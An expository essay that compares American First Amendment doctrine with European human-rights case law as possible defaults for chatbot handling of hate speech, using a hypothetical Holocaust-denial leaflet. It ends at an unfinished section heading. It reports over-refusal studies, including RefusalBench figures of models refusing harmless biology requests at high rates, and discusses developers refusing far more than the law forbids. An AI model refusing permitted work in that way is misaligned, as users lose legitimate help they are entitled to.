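# First Amendment and European hate-speech law as unstated defaults in AI models

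## What it means for a chatbot to follow one country's speech law

Hate speech is expression that attacks people because of a trait that a law or policy protects, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It has no single legal definition, and democracies disagree about how much of it to punish. Under the First Amendment to its Constitution, the United States punishes very little. The European Convention on Human Rights allows European countries to punish much more, and many do. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of 14 countries and classed only the United States as tolerating hate speech. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer people in both the United States and Europe, often using the same underlying model.

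Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a one-page leaflet, to hand out at a rally, arguing that the Nazi genocide of the Jews never happened. In the United States the leaflet is lawful, because the Supreme Court lets governments punish inflammatory advocacy only where the speaker aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to bring it about. In Germany, handing it out may be a crime under Section 130(3) of the Criminal Code, part of the offence of Volksverhetzung, or incitement to hatred. According to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, anyone who publicly, or at a meeting, approves of, denies or plays down a Nazi act of genocide in a way suited to disturb the public peace faces a fine or up to five years in prison. The German constitution's guarantee of free expression offers little protection here, because it does not cover conspiracy theories that assert false facts,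 according to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE.

A chatbot that serves both countries could write the leaflet for everyone, but German users may commit an offence by distributing it. If it refused everyone, a person in Ohio would lose help with speech that no American government could forbid. It could instead follow the law of the relevant country, but that requires deciding which country is relevant. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write that this could depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, the business deploying it or its user is, or where the people affected live. These places can differ, as when a user in Ohio wants the leaflet for a rally in Leipzig. It is also not obvious who should choose among them, and Kolt and colleagues name legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities.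 They note that most alignment methods currently train models either on companies' own policies or on individual users' preferences.

### States, companies and who owes whom free speech

Neither the First Amendment nor the Convention requires a private company's chatbot to write any particular content. The First Amendment restrains American governments, and the Convention binds the states that joined it. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) gives the traditional liberal view that free speech is a right against government interference and that a social media platform is not a government. A chatbot developer is not a government either. A company that refuses to write the leaflet therefore violates no one's First Amendment rights, and a user in Munich who was refused could bring a Convention complaint only against a state.

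American law also gives companies speech rights. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court stopped Florida from forcing newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting content moderation, Justice Kagan wrote that platforms make protected expressive choices when they apply their own standards to a feed. It is less settled whether training a chatbot counts as the same kind of choice. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that courts will probably protect a model's text as amplified human speech, partly for the sake of listeners, without treating the model as a speaker with rights. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects both harmful AI-generated content and platforms' moderation choices. If these arguments hold, an American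 legislature could not forbid a chatbot to write the leaflet, and probably could not require it to.

The developer may therefore refuse far more than German law punishes, but it cannot exempt itself or its users from that law. A model that refuses speech that is legal in the United States is not necessarily following a European standard, because it may be applying a company rule stricter than both American and European law.

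Some philosophers think companies have moral duties beyond what the law requires. Brown quotes Matthew Kramer, who argues that a company controlling a public forum has a moral duty to respect freedom of expression there, which includes remaining neutral. The argument applies less well to a chatbot than to a social network, because someone whose post a platform deletes loses access to that audience, while someone whose request a chatbot refuses can still write the text and post it. But this difference shrinks as more people write through chatbots, and a refusal would be harder to dismiss if every large developer's chatbot refused the same request.

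### Where a developer can draw the line

A user who gets a refusal sees only the product as a whole, but at least five parts of it could be responsible. A refusal here means declining all or part of a request, including by answering with the opposite of what the user asked for.

The most visible part is the model specification, a public document stating how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Its ban on hateful content sits at the highest level, "root", so neither users nor businesses building on the model can override it. The rule against gratuitous abuse sits lower, so users can override it, for example by asking the model to mock them for being bald. OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, but the list of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention hateful content.

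A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do with the model. It can cover conduct that the model cannot detect, such as spam, where each message may look harmless and the harm comes from sending thousands of them. OpenAI says it deals with such misuse mainly at the level of the whole system rather than through the model's behaviour.

Developers train a model to follow their written specifications by using human and AI feedback to score its answers against them, then adjusting the model towards the better-scoring answers. The resulting model follows the specifications only approximately. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from the text: training lags behind revisions, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers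 for unintended reasons that don't carry over to other situations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests to measure the gap. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants, but weaker evidence of what ChatGPT will do with the leaflet.

Filters are separate programs that check a prompt or an answer and can block it regardless of what the model would have written. They sometimes leave traces. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that refusals from the Chinese developer DeepSeek often came as an error code with the message "Content Exists Risk", even though the request was correctly formatted, while others came in ordinary sentences. The error code suggests a filter outside the model, but a refusal in ordinary sentences could be either the model's own or a canned reply.

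A rule for one country can also go in the system prompt, text that a developer or deploying business places ahead of the conversation and that users do not normally see. This is probably the easiest place to put such a rule, since changing the prompt requires no retraining. Kolt and colleagues suggest using it this way, combined with location data. OpenAI promises further transparency for its own consumer products when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour through system messages or because of local law.

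A model's default is what it does when neither the user nor the deploying business has given instructions on the point. (OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for behaviour that users or businesses can override.) All five parts can shape a default, and a transcript of a refusal rarely shows which of them did.

### Copying, coincidence and cause

People who say that a chatbot "follows" American or European speech law may mean that its written rules copy the law, that its behaviour coincides with the law, or that the law caused the behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence, because none of them establishes the other two.

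One identifies copying by comparing a chatbot's rules with the text of a law. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a plain example, a sample rule that requires an AI system's answers to respect freedom of expression as enshrined in international human rights law. The rule names the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The paper also includes several rewordings that keep the freedoms and drop the treaties. A reader who saw only a reworded version would not know where it came from, so a missing citation does not rule out borrowing, though whoever alleges borrowing must still prove it. OpenAI's rule on hateful content cites no statute or treaty. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that its root-level rules are partly meant to keep models from violating laws, but it does not specify whose laws.

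Checking whether a model's behavior coincides with a country's law means comparing its outputs with legal outcomes, and a single request shows very little. A model that refuses the Holocaust-denial leaflet matches German law on that leaflet. The same refusal would also fit a company policy against offending customers, or a model that refuses anything about the Holocaust, including school essays. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, point out that one utterance can be legally protected, removable under a platform's policy, and labelled both toxic and non-toxic in different research datasets, without anyone being inconsistent. Telling these standards apart requires testing the model on a range of requests for which they would produce different results.

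Cause is the hardest of the three to show. The natural test is whether a model's behaviour changes with jurisdiction, but the results so far are mixed and mostly concern other kinds of sensitive content. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused most often in Russian. This suggests that they were tailored to a domestic audience, but it doesn't show whether the reason was a statute, an informal instruction or commercial caution. Many other models showed no clear home-country pattern.

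*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) varied the country that the sensitive content came from, and each model's refusals stayed much the same. The model that most often refused outright was a small version of Llama, from the American company Meta, and the one that refused least was Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. If home speech law drove refusals, we would expect the order to be closer to the reverse. The paper's explanation for Mixtral is that its developers probably applied no explicit safety training.

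*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts and detected no effect of the developer's jurisdiction on refusals, though its test was too weak to detect a moderate one. The three models that refused harmless requests most often were Kimi K2.6 from China (91.5%) and two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 (76.6%) and GPT-5.5 (57.9%).

Law may still influence how a chatbot handles speech. OpenAI's stated goals include protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm", which makes law one pressure among others but doesn't specify which country's law. Better evidence that a law shaped a chatbot's behaviour would be a developer's statement that it changed a rule to comply with a named law, a change in behaviour soon after a law took effect, or different answers to users in different countries who make the same request.

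### Six questions for comparing standards

Asking the same questions of a criminal statute, a company policy and a table of refusals makes them easier to compare. Lawyers already work this way. The factors in the United Nations' Rabat test for incitement, as Berezin and colleagues list them, are context, speaker, intent, content, extent and likelihood. Rizwan and colleagues applied questionnaires to national laws, platform policies and research datasets, and found that only 16% of the dataset papers aligned with any country's regulation. For chatbots, six questions cover most of the comparison.

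- Which groups does the standard cover? *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) trained a program to apply European Union law and found that hateful wording was not enough to go on. The program also had to learn whether the target was a group and whether the law protected that group, and it wrongly marked as punishable a post about one that the law did not. The categories there were nationality, race, religion and ethnicity. OpenAI's list also takes in gender, sexual orientation and disability.

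- What harm counts? It might be violence, hatred, a breach of the public peace, or simply degrading language. The answer can vary within one statute. Section 130(5), which the German parliament added in 2022 to cover the denial of genocides and war crimes more generally, requires speech suited to stir up hatred or violence as well as to disturb the peace, according to the Bundestag research service.

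- How near must the harm be? American law asks for imminence, meaning that the lawless action urged is about to happen. The German provisions ask whether the speech is of a kind suited to disturb the peace, which it can be on a quiet afternoon when nobody riots.

- What must the speaker intend? Courts can hear evidence about this. A chatbot, as OpenAI observes, rarely knows a user's intent or what the user will do with the text, so a developer's rule will tend to judge the words it can see.

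- Must the speech be public? Brown separates a person's private dialogue with a chatbot from the later publication of what it wrote. Section 130(3) applies to statements made publicly or at a meeting. OpenAI's ban has no such condition, and one of its examples is a refusal to list reasons for putting Christians into camps, a request with no audience beyond the person typing.

- Which contexts are exempt? OpenAI allows hateful material in critical or educational settings. It also tells its models to translate restricted text that a user pastes in, on the reasoning that the user already has it. A person who wrote the leaflet in English could thus, under the Spec, have it put into German, though the translation would be no more lawful to hand out in Leipzig.

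## American law: when hateful speech may be punished

American law has no offence of hate speech. A government can punish hateful words only if they fall under one of a few exceptions to the First Amendment, such as incitement or threats, and even then it may not single out opinions it dislikes. This ban on viewpoint discrimination has a different history from the incitement rule, which deals with speech that urges people to break the law. The Holocaust-denial leaflet urges nobody to do anything illegal, so the ban on viewpoint discrimination is its main protection.

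### From "clear and present danger" to *Brandenburg*

For half a century before *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court used a test that let the government punish more speech than it can now. Justice William O. Douglas told the history of that test in his *Brandenburg* concurrence. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), which concerned pamphlets urging resistance to the First World War draft, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress could prevent. The Court upheld Schenck's conviction, even though that phrase sounds strict. It also upheld the conviction of the socialist leader Eugene Debs for a speech against the war that, in the Court's view, would naturally obstruct recruiting. Holmes soon began to dissent when his colleagues upheld convictions under his test.

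The Court then weakened the test. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), it let California outlaw the advocacy of violent political change on the ground that such advocacy was dangerous in itself. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), it upheld the convictions of Communists for conspiring to teach and advocate the overthrow of the government. It used a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand, under which courts asked whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction on speech. If the feared evil is a revolution, this formula can justify prison for speech that has almost no chance of causing one.

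Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The reporter's film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, burning a large cross, with only the participants and the news crew present. In his speech, Brandenburg said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing the white race, there might have to be "some revengeance taken", and he announced a Fourth of July march on Congress. In a second film he said that black people should go back to Africa and Jews to Israel. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

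The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. It held that a state may forbid advocacy of force or law-breaking only if it is both "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and "likely to incite or produce such action". In a short, unsigned opinion, the Court presented this as the principle behind its decisions since *Whitney*, including *Dennis*, which is a generous reading of *Dennis*. Douglas and Justice Hugo Black joined the opinion but wanted the Court to drop the "clear and present danger" test. Douglas described the threats as "often loud but always puny" in the cases where judges had applied that test.

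Ohio had charged Brandenburg with advocating violence, and the Court ruled on that charge. It did not separately address the racial abuse in the films, leaving to later cases whether a state could punish such abuse in itself.

### Direction, imminence and likelihood

A government has to prove direction, imminence and likelihood separately. If any of these is missing, the speech keeps its protection.

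The Supreme Court case *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) arose from an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University. Between 100 and 150 people blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies walked up it to clear them. Gregory Hess, standing off the street, said loudly either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again". The sheriff arrested him, and the Indiana courts found that he had intended to incite the crowd and was likely to succeed.

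The Supreme Court disagreed on every part of the test. Two witnesses had testified that Hess did not seem to be urging the crowd back into the street or addressing anyone in particular, so the Court found that he was not advocating any action in the normal sense. On imminence, it read "later" as at worst a call for illegal action "at some indefinite future time", and possibly as advice to calm down. It found no evidence that disorder was likely to follow at once, and refused to let Indiana rely on a mere "tendency to lead to violence". Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that a loud remark to a crowd that has just left the street can easily be an exhortation, and that the trial court had been free to disbelieve the two witnesses. He had a point about the evidence, because the majority was interpreting the facts for itself and in the speaker's favour.

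Charles Evers, the Mississippi field secretary of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), used much stronger words during a boycott of white merchants in Claiborne County that he had helped to organise in 1966. The boycotters wanted desegregated schools, black police officers and an end to verbal abuse by the police. In April 1969, after police officers shot and killed a young black man, Evers told a crowd of several hundred that if anyone was caught shopping in the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck." A Mississippi judge held Evers, the NAACP and more than a hundred others liable to the merchants for $1,250,699. The state's supreme court ordered the sum recalculated but upheld the liability.

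The Supreme Court reversed in *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). It accepted that listeners might have thought Evers was inviting violence, or at least trying to frighten them. But the trial judge had found no violence after the 1969 speeches. The 1966 attacks he identified, including shots at houses and a brick through a windshield, came weeks or months after Evers's speech that year, with one possible exception. The Court added that if violence had followed the strong language, there would have been "a substantial question" whether Evers was liable. Courts thus judge the likelihood of violence partly in hindsight, so two people who give the same speech can face different legal risks depending on what their audiences do next.

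The Court has never said how many hours or days "imminent" allows. More importantly for chatbots, Hess and Evers won because of facts outside their words: where the speaker stood, whom he was facing, and what the crowd did afterwards. When a model drafts a speech, no crowd has heard it yet, so the draft would rarely count as incitement under *Brandenburg*, however violent its language. A developer can still ban text that calls for violence, but that ban will cover much speech that *Brandenburg* protects.

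### The ban on viewpoint discrimination

American courts distinguish between restricting a subject and restricting an opinion about it. A ban on all election posters near a courthouse is based on content. If it covered only one party's posters, it would be based on viewpoint, which courts treat as more serious. Laws based on content normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it.

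The leading hate-speech case began when teenagers allegedly burned a cross on a black family's lawn in St. Paul, Minnesota. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against displaying a symbol that the person knows or should know "arouses anger, alarm or resentment" on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court tried to save the ordinance by reading it to cover only fighting words, meaning personal insults likely to provoke immediate violence, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Supreme Court still struck down the ordinance in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a city may ban all fighting words but may not ban only those that express racial or religious hostility. He pointed out that the ordinance would allow a sign insulting anti-Catholic bigots but not one insulting Catholics. The city, he wrote, could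 not "license one side of a debate to fight freestyle" while making the other follow boxing rules, which the encyclopedia entry *R. A. V. v. City of St. Paul* calls perhaps the opinion's most famous line.

All nine justices voted to strike down the ordinance, but only five accepted this reasoning. According to Middle Tennessee State University's article *R.A.V. v. St. Paul*, the other four thought the ordinance covered too much speech. A city could have fixed that by writing a narrower ordinance, but Scalia's objection is much harder to avoid, because a law against hate speech has to specify which hatreds it covers.

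*Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) applied similar reasoning to a private lawsuit. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of a Marine killed in Iraq, carrying signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers" and others attacking gay people. The Marine's father sued for emotional distress, and a jury awarded him millions of dollars. The Court voted eight to one to set the award aside, because the signs dealt with public issues and the picketers stood peacefully on public land where they had a right to be. The ruling does not extend to a campaign against a private person over a private matter, and the Court left room for neutral rules that keep all protesters away from funerals.

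*Matal v. Tam* (2017) arose when the federal trademark office refused to register the name of The Slants, an Asian-American rock band that had chosen the slur to reclaim it. The refusal, which was not a punishment, rested on a law against trademarks that disparage people. All eight participating justices found viewpoint discrimination, though they divided evenly between two opinions. Justice Samuel Alito responded to the argument that the law treated all groups equally by writing, "Giving offense is a viewpoint." On that reasoning, a hate-speech law that protects every race and religion still discriminates by viewpoint, because it permits praise of a group but forbids contempt for it.

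The latest ruling on this point is the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to offer acceptance or help with a gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for eight justices that the law dictated which views she could express, and that a state cannot escape the First Amendment by calling speech "treatment". The Court sent the case back for strict scrutiny. Howe (2026) reported in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban* that the Court also hinted strongly that the law would fail. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone, arguing that Colorado was holding Chiles to the same standard of care as any other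 medical professional.

*Chiles* applied the viewpoint rule to licensed professionals without changing the tests for incitement or threats, which were not at issue. The decision shows how little room the rule leaves for balancing. A law professor wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the Court hardly discussed compelling interests or narrow tailoring, and that the case was "largely over" once the Court had identified viewpoint discrimination. A European court would spend most of its judgment on that kind of balancing.

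American law fairly clearly protects the Holocaust-denial leaflet, because a law against denying the genocide would allow one answer to a historical question and forbid the other. The leaflet's falsity would not save the law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal ban on lying about military medals and declined to treat falsehood as a separate exception to First Amendment protection. If Congress enacted OpenAI's rule against hateful content, with its list of protected characteristics, courts would very probably strike it down too. A model that followed only American law would have rules on incitement, threats and the other exceptions, but no rule on hateful content.

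### What the government can still punish

A threat can be punished even if the violence is not imminent. *Virginia v. Black* (2003) involved two cross burnings, one at a Klan rally held with the landowner's permission and one in a black neighbour's yard. The Court held that Virginia could ban cross burning done to intimidate. Unlike St. Paul's ordinance, the Virginia law applied whatever the victim's race or religion. But four justices, in the lead opinion, rejected a provision that let juries infer the intent to intimidate from the burning alone, since the Klan also burns crosses as a ritual among its own members. The usual definition of a true threat comes from this case. It is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group.

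In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state must prove recklessness to punish someone for making threats, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you". She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, which the Court held was not enough.

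Recklessness is easier to prove than the intent that *Brandenburg* requires. Justice Elena Kagan explained that the strict rule for incitement protects political advocacy that comes very close to incitement, and that threats need less of this protection. Whether something is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, so a developer can often recognise one from the text. This makes the threats exception easier to turn into a rule for a chatbot than the incitement exception.

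American law deals with harassment mainly as a form of discrimination. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can owe damages when abuse based on race, religion or sex is severe or pervasive enough to create a hostile workplace. Months of slurs from a supervisor may meet that standard, though a single offensive joke usually won't. The Supreme Court has never fully explained how this fits with the viewpoint rule, but Scalia suggested in *R.A.V.* that a law aimed at discriminatory conduct can incidentally cover some speech. For similar reasons, the Court unanimously held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that a state can punish a criminal more heavily for choosing a victim by race. The motive affects only the sentence for an act, such as assault, that is already a crime.

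Advertisements for housing and jobs are another exception. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to advertise a racial or religious preference among tenants. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. Such advertisements are unprotected because they propose an illegal transaction. A chatbot could write both a rental listing that says "no Muslims", which a landlord may not legally publish, and an essay arguing that landlords should be free to refuse Muslims, which the First Amendment protects.

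The exception for terrorist groups depends on whom the speaker works with. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which the government had designated as terrorist organisations, how to pursue their aims peacefully through international law. Federal law forbids material support to such groups, including training and expert advice. The Supreme Court recalled in *Chiles* that it had treated this as a restriction on the content of speech and had applied demanding scrutiny. The restriction survived by six votes to three, a rare result under that scrutiny. The ban covers speech under a group's direction or in coordination with it, so a person who independently writes a pamphlet praising the Tamil Tigers commits no crime under it.

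### What became of group libel

The United States once came close to having a hate-speech exception. In 1950 Joseph Beauharnais, who led a white supremacist group in Chicago, distributed leaflets that accused black people of rape, robbery and other crimes and called on the city to stop them from moving into white neighbourhoods. Illinois fined him $200 under a law against publications that portrayed a race or religion as depraved or criminal and exposed its members to contempt. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a state could punish libel of an individual and could therefore punish libel of a group.

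The Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, but later decisions removed most of its support, and a prosecutor who relied on it today would be unlikely to win. Frankfurter had assumed that libel fell wholly outside the First Amendment. The Court rejected that assumption in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and made it much harder for officials to win libel suits. It also required that a libel concern the particular person who sues, which a statement about millions of people ordinarily does not. In the late 1970s the Chicago suburb of Skokie, home to many Holocaust survivors, tried to keep out a Nazi march. A federal appeals court struck down the town's ordinances and doubted that *Beauharnais* was still good law. After *R.A.V.*, a group-libel law that protected races and religions would also face the viewpoint objection.

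### Distrust of government and Waldron's objection

Defenders of the American rule usually argue that officials are bad at deciding which opinions are too dangerous to allow, and have an interest in deciding wrongly. This argument does not depend on hate speech having any value. Frederick Schauer developed a version of it in *Free Speech: A Philosophical Enquiry* (1982). *Claiborne Hardware* is good evidence for it. Mississippi's courts used Evers's threatening language to justify a ruinous judgment against people boycotting segregated businesses, and a precedent won by a Klansman helped to save them.

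Kagan made a related point in *Chiles*, that a state opposed to gay rights could pass the "mirror image" of Colorado's law, banning therapy that affirms a young person's sexual orientation, and the same First Amendment objection would protect the therapist. Under a broad hate-speech statute, officials would decide whom to prosecute, and recent federal conduct gives some reason to worry about how they would use that power. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* describes how the Trump administration promised to restore free speech, then barred the Associated Press from events over its choice of place names and began deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants for their online posts.

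This defence is limited because American courts already trust officials to identify threats, libel and obscenity, which also require judgement and invite abuse. Defenders of the rule need to show that hate speech is different. Their best answer is that hateful opinions overlap with ordinary political views, for instance on immigration or religion, much more than threats do.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks people who defend legal protection for hateful speech overlook its main harm. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he asks readers to imagine a Muslim father walking with his children past posters that tell people not to serve Muslims or speak to them. Waldron is concerned with the family's standing in society, not their hurt feelings. He argues that in a decent society, people can go about their business assured that others accept them as equals, without having to think about it.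 In his view, hateful posters and leaflets weaken that assurance and show other bigots that they are not alone. He therefore cares more about lasting, visible material than about an insult shouted in anger, and he thinks it makes sense to treat the problem as group libel. To the argument that governments can't be trusted to restrict speech, he replies that modern governments can withstand criticism much more easily than vulnerable minorities can withstand attacks on their standing.

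Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known philosophical reply to laws of this kind. He argued that a majority may force a bigot to obey laws against discrimination only if the bigot had a fair chance to speak against them, and that silencing people beforehand damages the legitimacy of those laws. Waldron answers that legitimacy is a matter of degree, and that a narrow hate-speech law leaves opponents free to make their political case in less abusive terms. His answer works better for opposition to immigration, which people can express without calling immigrants vermin, than for Holocaust denial, which has no moderate version.

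Other critics doubt that the laws would help. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *HATE* (2018) that governments often use such laws against minorities and dissidents, and that public replies to bigotry work better. Bans may also miss the cause of the insecurity. The father in Waldron's example may feel insecure because employers turn him down and neighbours avoid him, rather than because of the posters. Removing the posters would then hide the hostility without reducing it. Hate speech need not be the only cause for Waldron's argument to work, but bans must restore a meaningful amount of assurance, which is hard to measure. Someone who thinks the effect is large and prosecutors are mostly fair will probably side with Waldron.

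Both arguments apply differently to a developer than to a government. A developer cannot imprison anyone, so distrust of prosecutors is a weaker reason for it to write the leaflet. Waldron's argument is about what people see in public, so it gives a developer a reason to refuse the Holocaust-denial leaflet, which the user plans to hand out at a rally, but much less reason to refuse to tell someone in a private conversation what deniers believe.

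## The European Court of Human Rights on Articles 10 and 17

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that one of the 46 states bound by the European Convention has violated it. A person convicted of hate speech can complain there after running out of appeals at home. The Court cannot quash the conviction, but it can rule that the state violated the Convention and order it to pay compensation. American courts treat a law against one opinion as almost always invalid, whereas the European Court examines whether the state had good enough reasons on the facts of the case. For some speech, it does not examine the state's reasons at all.

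### Two routes through the Convention

Article 10 gives everyone freedom of expression but lets states restrict it for listed purposes, such as preventing disorder or protecting "the reputation or rights of others". Under the Court's proportionality test, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of the listed aims, and be necessary in a democratic society. A vague law can fail the first requirement. In *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* (2011), the Court found that a ban on "denigrating Turkishness" was too broad to count as a proper legal basis. Most hate-speech cases depend on whether the restriction was necessary, which the Court decides by examining the state's reasons and comparing the penalty with the aim.

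The usual starting point is *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 also protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But Richard Handyside, who had published a book for schoolchildren with frank advice on sex, lost the case. The Court let Britain seize the book because it considered national authorities better placed to judge what public morals required, a latitude lawyers call the margin of appreciation. *Hate speech* (2024), a summary of the case law by the Court's registry, pairs the *Handyside* principle with a later one, that states may sometimes need to punish expression that spreads or justifies hatred based on intolerance.

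Article 17, the abuse clause, bars anyone from using the Convention to justify acts aimed at destroying the rights it guarantees. Its drafters were thinking of totalitarian parties that use democratic freedoms to abolish democracy. When the Court applies the clause directly to speech, Article 10 no longer covers that speech, and the Court rejects the Article 10 complaint without a proportionality test. The speaker keeps other rights; for example, a Spanish bookseller convicted over Nazi literature could still complain that his trial was unfair.

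The European Court of Human Rights' *ECtHR Factsheet on Hate Speech* (2023) calls the two routes exclusion from protection and restriction of protection. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), it can also take a middle course by keeping a case under Article 10 but counting the abusive aim heavily against the speaker. The Court applies Article 17 directly only in extreme cases in which the abuse is "immediately clear".

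### Speech the Court weighed under Article 10

Jens Olaf Jersild, a Danish television journalist, broadcast an interview with young racists who called black people and foreign workers "animals". Danish courts convicted the youths for their remarks and Jersild for helping to spread them. In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the Court agreed that Article 10 did not protect the youths' remarks, but held by twelve votes to seven that punishing the journalist violated it. The Court reasoned that his introduction and questions set him apart from the youths, and that the programme as a whole was meant to expose and explain them.

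Daniel Féret, chairman of Belgium's far-right National Front and a member of parliament, was convicted over his own party's material. The party's leaflets and programme called for sending non-European job-seekers home, turning refugee hostels into shelters for homeless Belgians, and putting immigrants in a separate social security fund. One poster showed a veiled woman and a man in a turban, and blamed the attacks of September 11 on the "couscous clan". The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Féret c. Belgique* (2009) records that the Brussels appeal court found incitement to discrimination, segregation and hatred, but not to violence as such. The appeal court sentenced Féret to 250 hours of work in services that help foreigners integrate, and barred him from standing for election for ten years.

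The Strasbourg Court accepted Féret's conviction by four votes to three. According to Law and Pluralism's *Féret v. Belgium*, the majority thought that hate speech need not call for violence or crime, and that politicians should avoid comments that might foster intolerance. The majority also thought that an election campaign made racist remarks more harmful, though in other cases the Court has treated an approaching election as a reason to let opinions circulate more freely.

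The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Vejdeland and Others v. Sweden* (2012) also concerned leaflets. Tor Fredrik Vejdeland and three other men had left about a hundred of them in or on pupils' lockers at an upper secondary school. The leaflets described homosexuality as a "deviant sexual proclivity", blamed gay people's promiscuity for the spread of HIV, and accused gay lobby groups of playing down paedophilia. Swedish judges were divided over the case. A district court convicted the men, an appeal court acquitted them, and the Supreme Court convicted them again by three votes to two. It gave three of them suspended sentences with fines of about €200 to €2,000 and put the fourth on probation. Months earlier, the same court had acquitted a pastor who expressed contempt for gay people in a sermon to his own congregation.

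The Strasbourg Court unanimously found no violation. It conceded that the leaflets did not directly recommend hateful acts, but called their claims serious and prejudicial. It noted that the pupils were at an impressionable age and could not refuse the leaflets, and that the penalties were fairly light. It also endorsed the Swedish court's view that speakers should as far as possible avoid "unwarrantably offensive" statements (quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Strasbourg rules on anti-gay speech for the first time*, 2012), which is hard to reconcile with the protection *Handyside* gives to offensive speech.

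In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the Court ruled for the speaker by ten votes to seven. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had said at three public events in Switzerland that the Ottoman massacres and deportations of Armenians were not genocide, and that the claim of genocide was an "international lie". Swiss courts convicted him. The Grand Chamber, the Court's panel of 17 judges for its most important cases, noted that he had not denied the killings or abused the victims, and that he blamed "imperialists" rather than Armenians. About 90 years had passed since the events, Switzerland had no direct link to them, and there was no sign of serious friction between its Turks and Armenians. The judges also did not believe that convicting him made Armenians in Switzerland safer.

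*Sanchez v. France* (2023) extended responsibility to other people's words. Julien Sanchez, a National Front election candidate, left up comments on his public Facebook page in which other users attacked Muslims, and French courts fined him as well as the commenters. The Grand Chamber accepted his fine by thirteen votes to four, while repeating that limits on an opposition politician's speech call for its "closest scrutiny". It took into account that Sanchez knew of the comments and was a public figure, that anyone could read the page, and that an election was under way. Judge Kūris voted with the majority but admitted to "strong hesitations". He saw merit in the dissent of Judge Bošnjak, who doubted that Sanchez could have foreseen his liability or that the fine was necessary.

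In *Alexandru Pătraşcu v. Romania* (2025), the Court found a violation where Romanian courts had held a man civilly liable for his own Facebook statements and for other people's comments on his page. The dispute concerned reputation rather than hatred of a group, but the ruling suggests that *Sanchez* does not always allow states to punish people for what appears under their posts.

### Speech the Court excluded under Article 17

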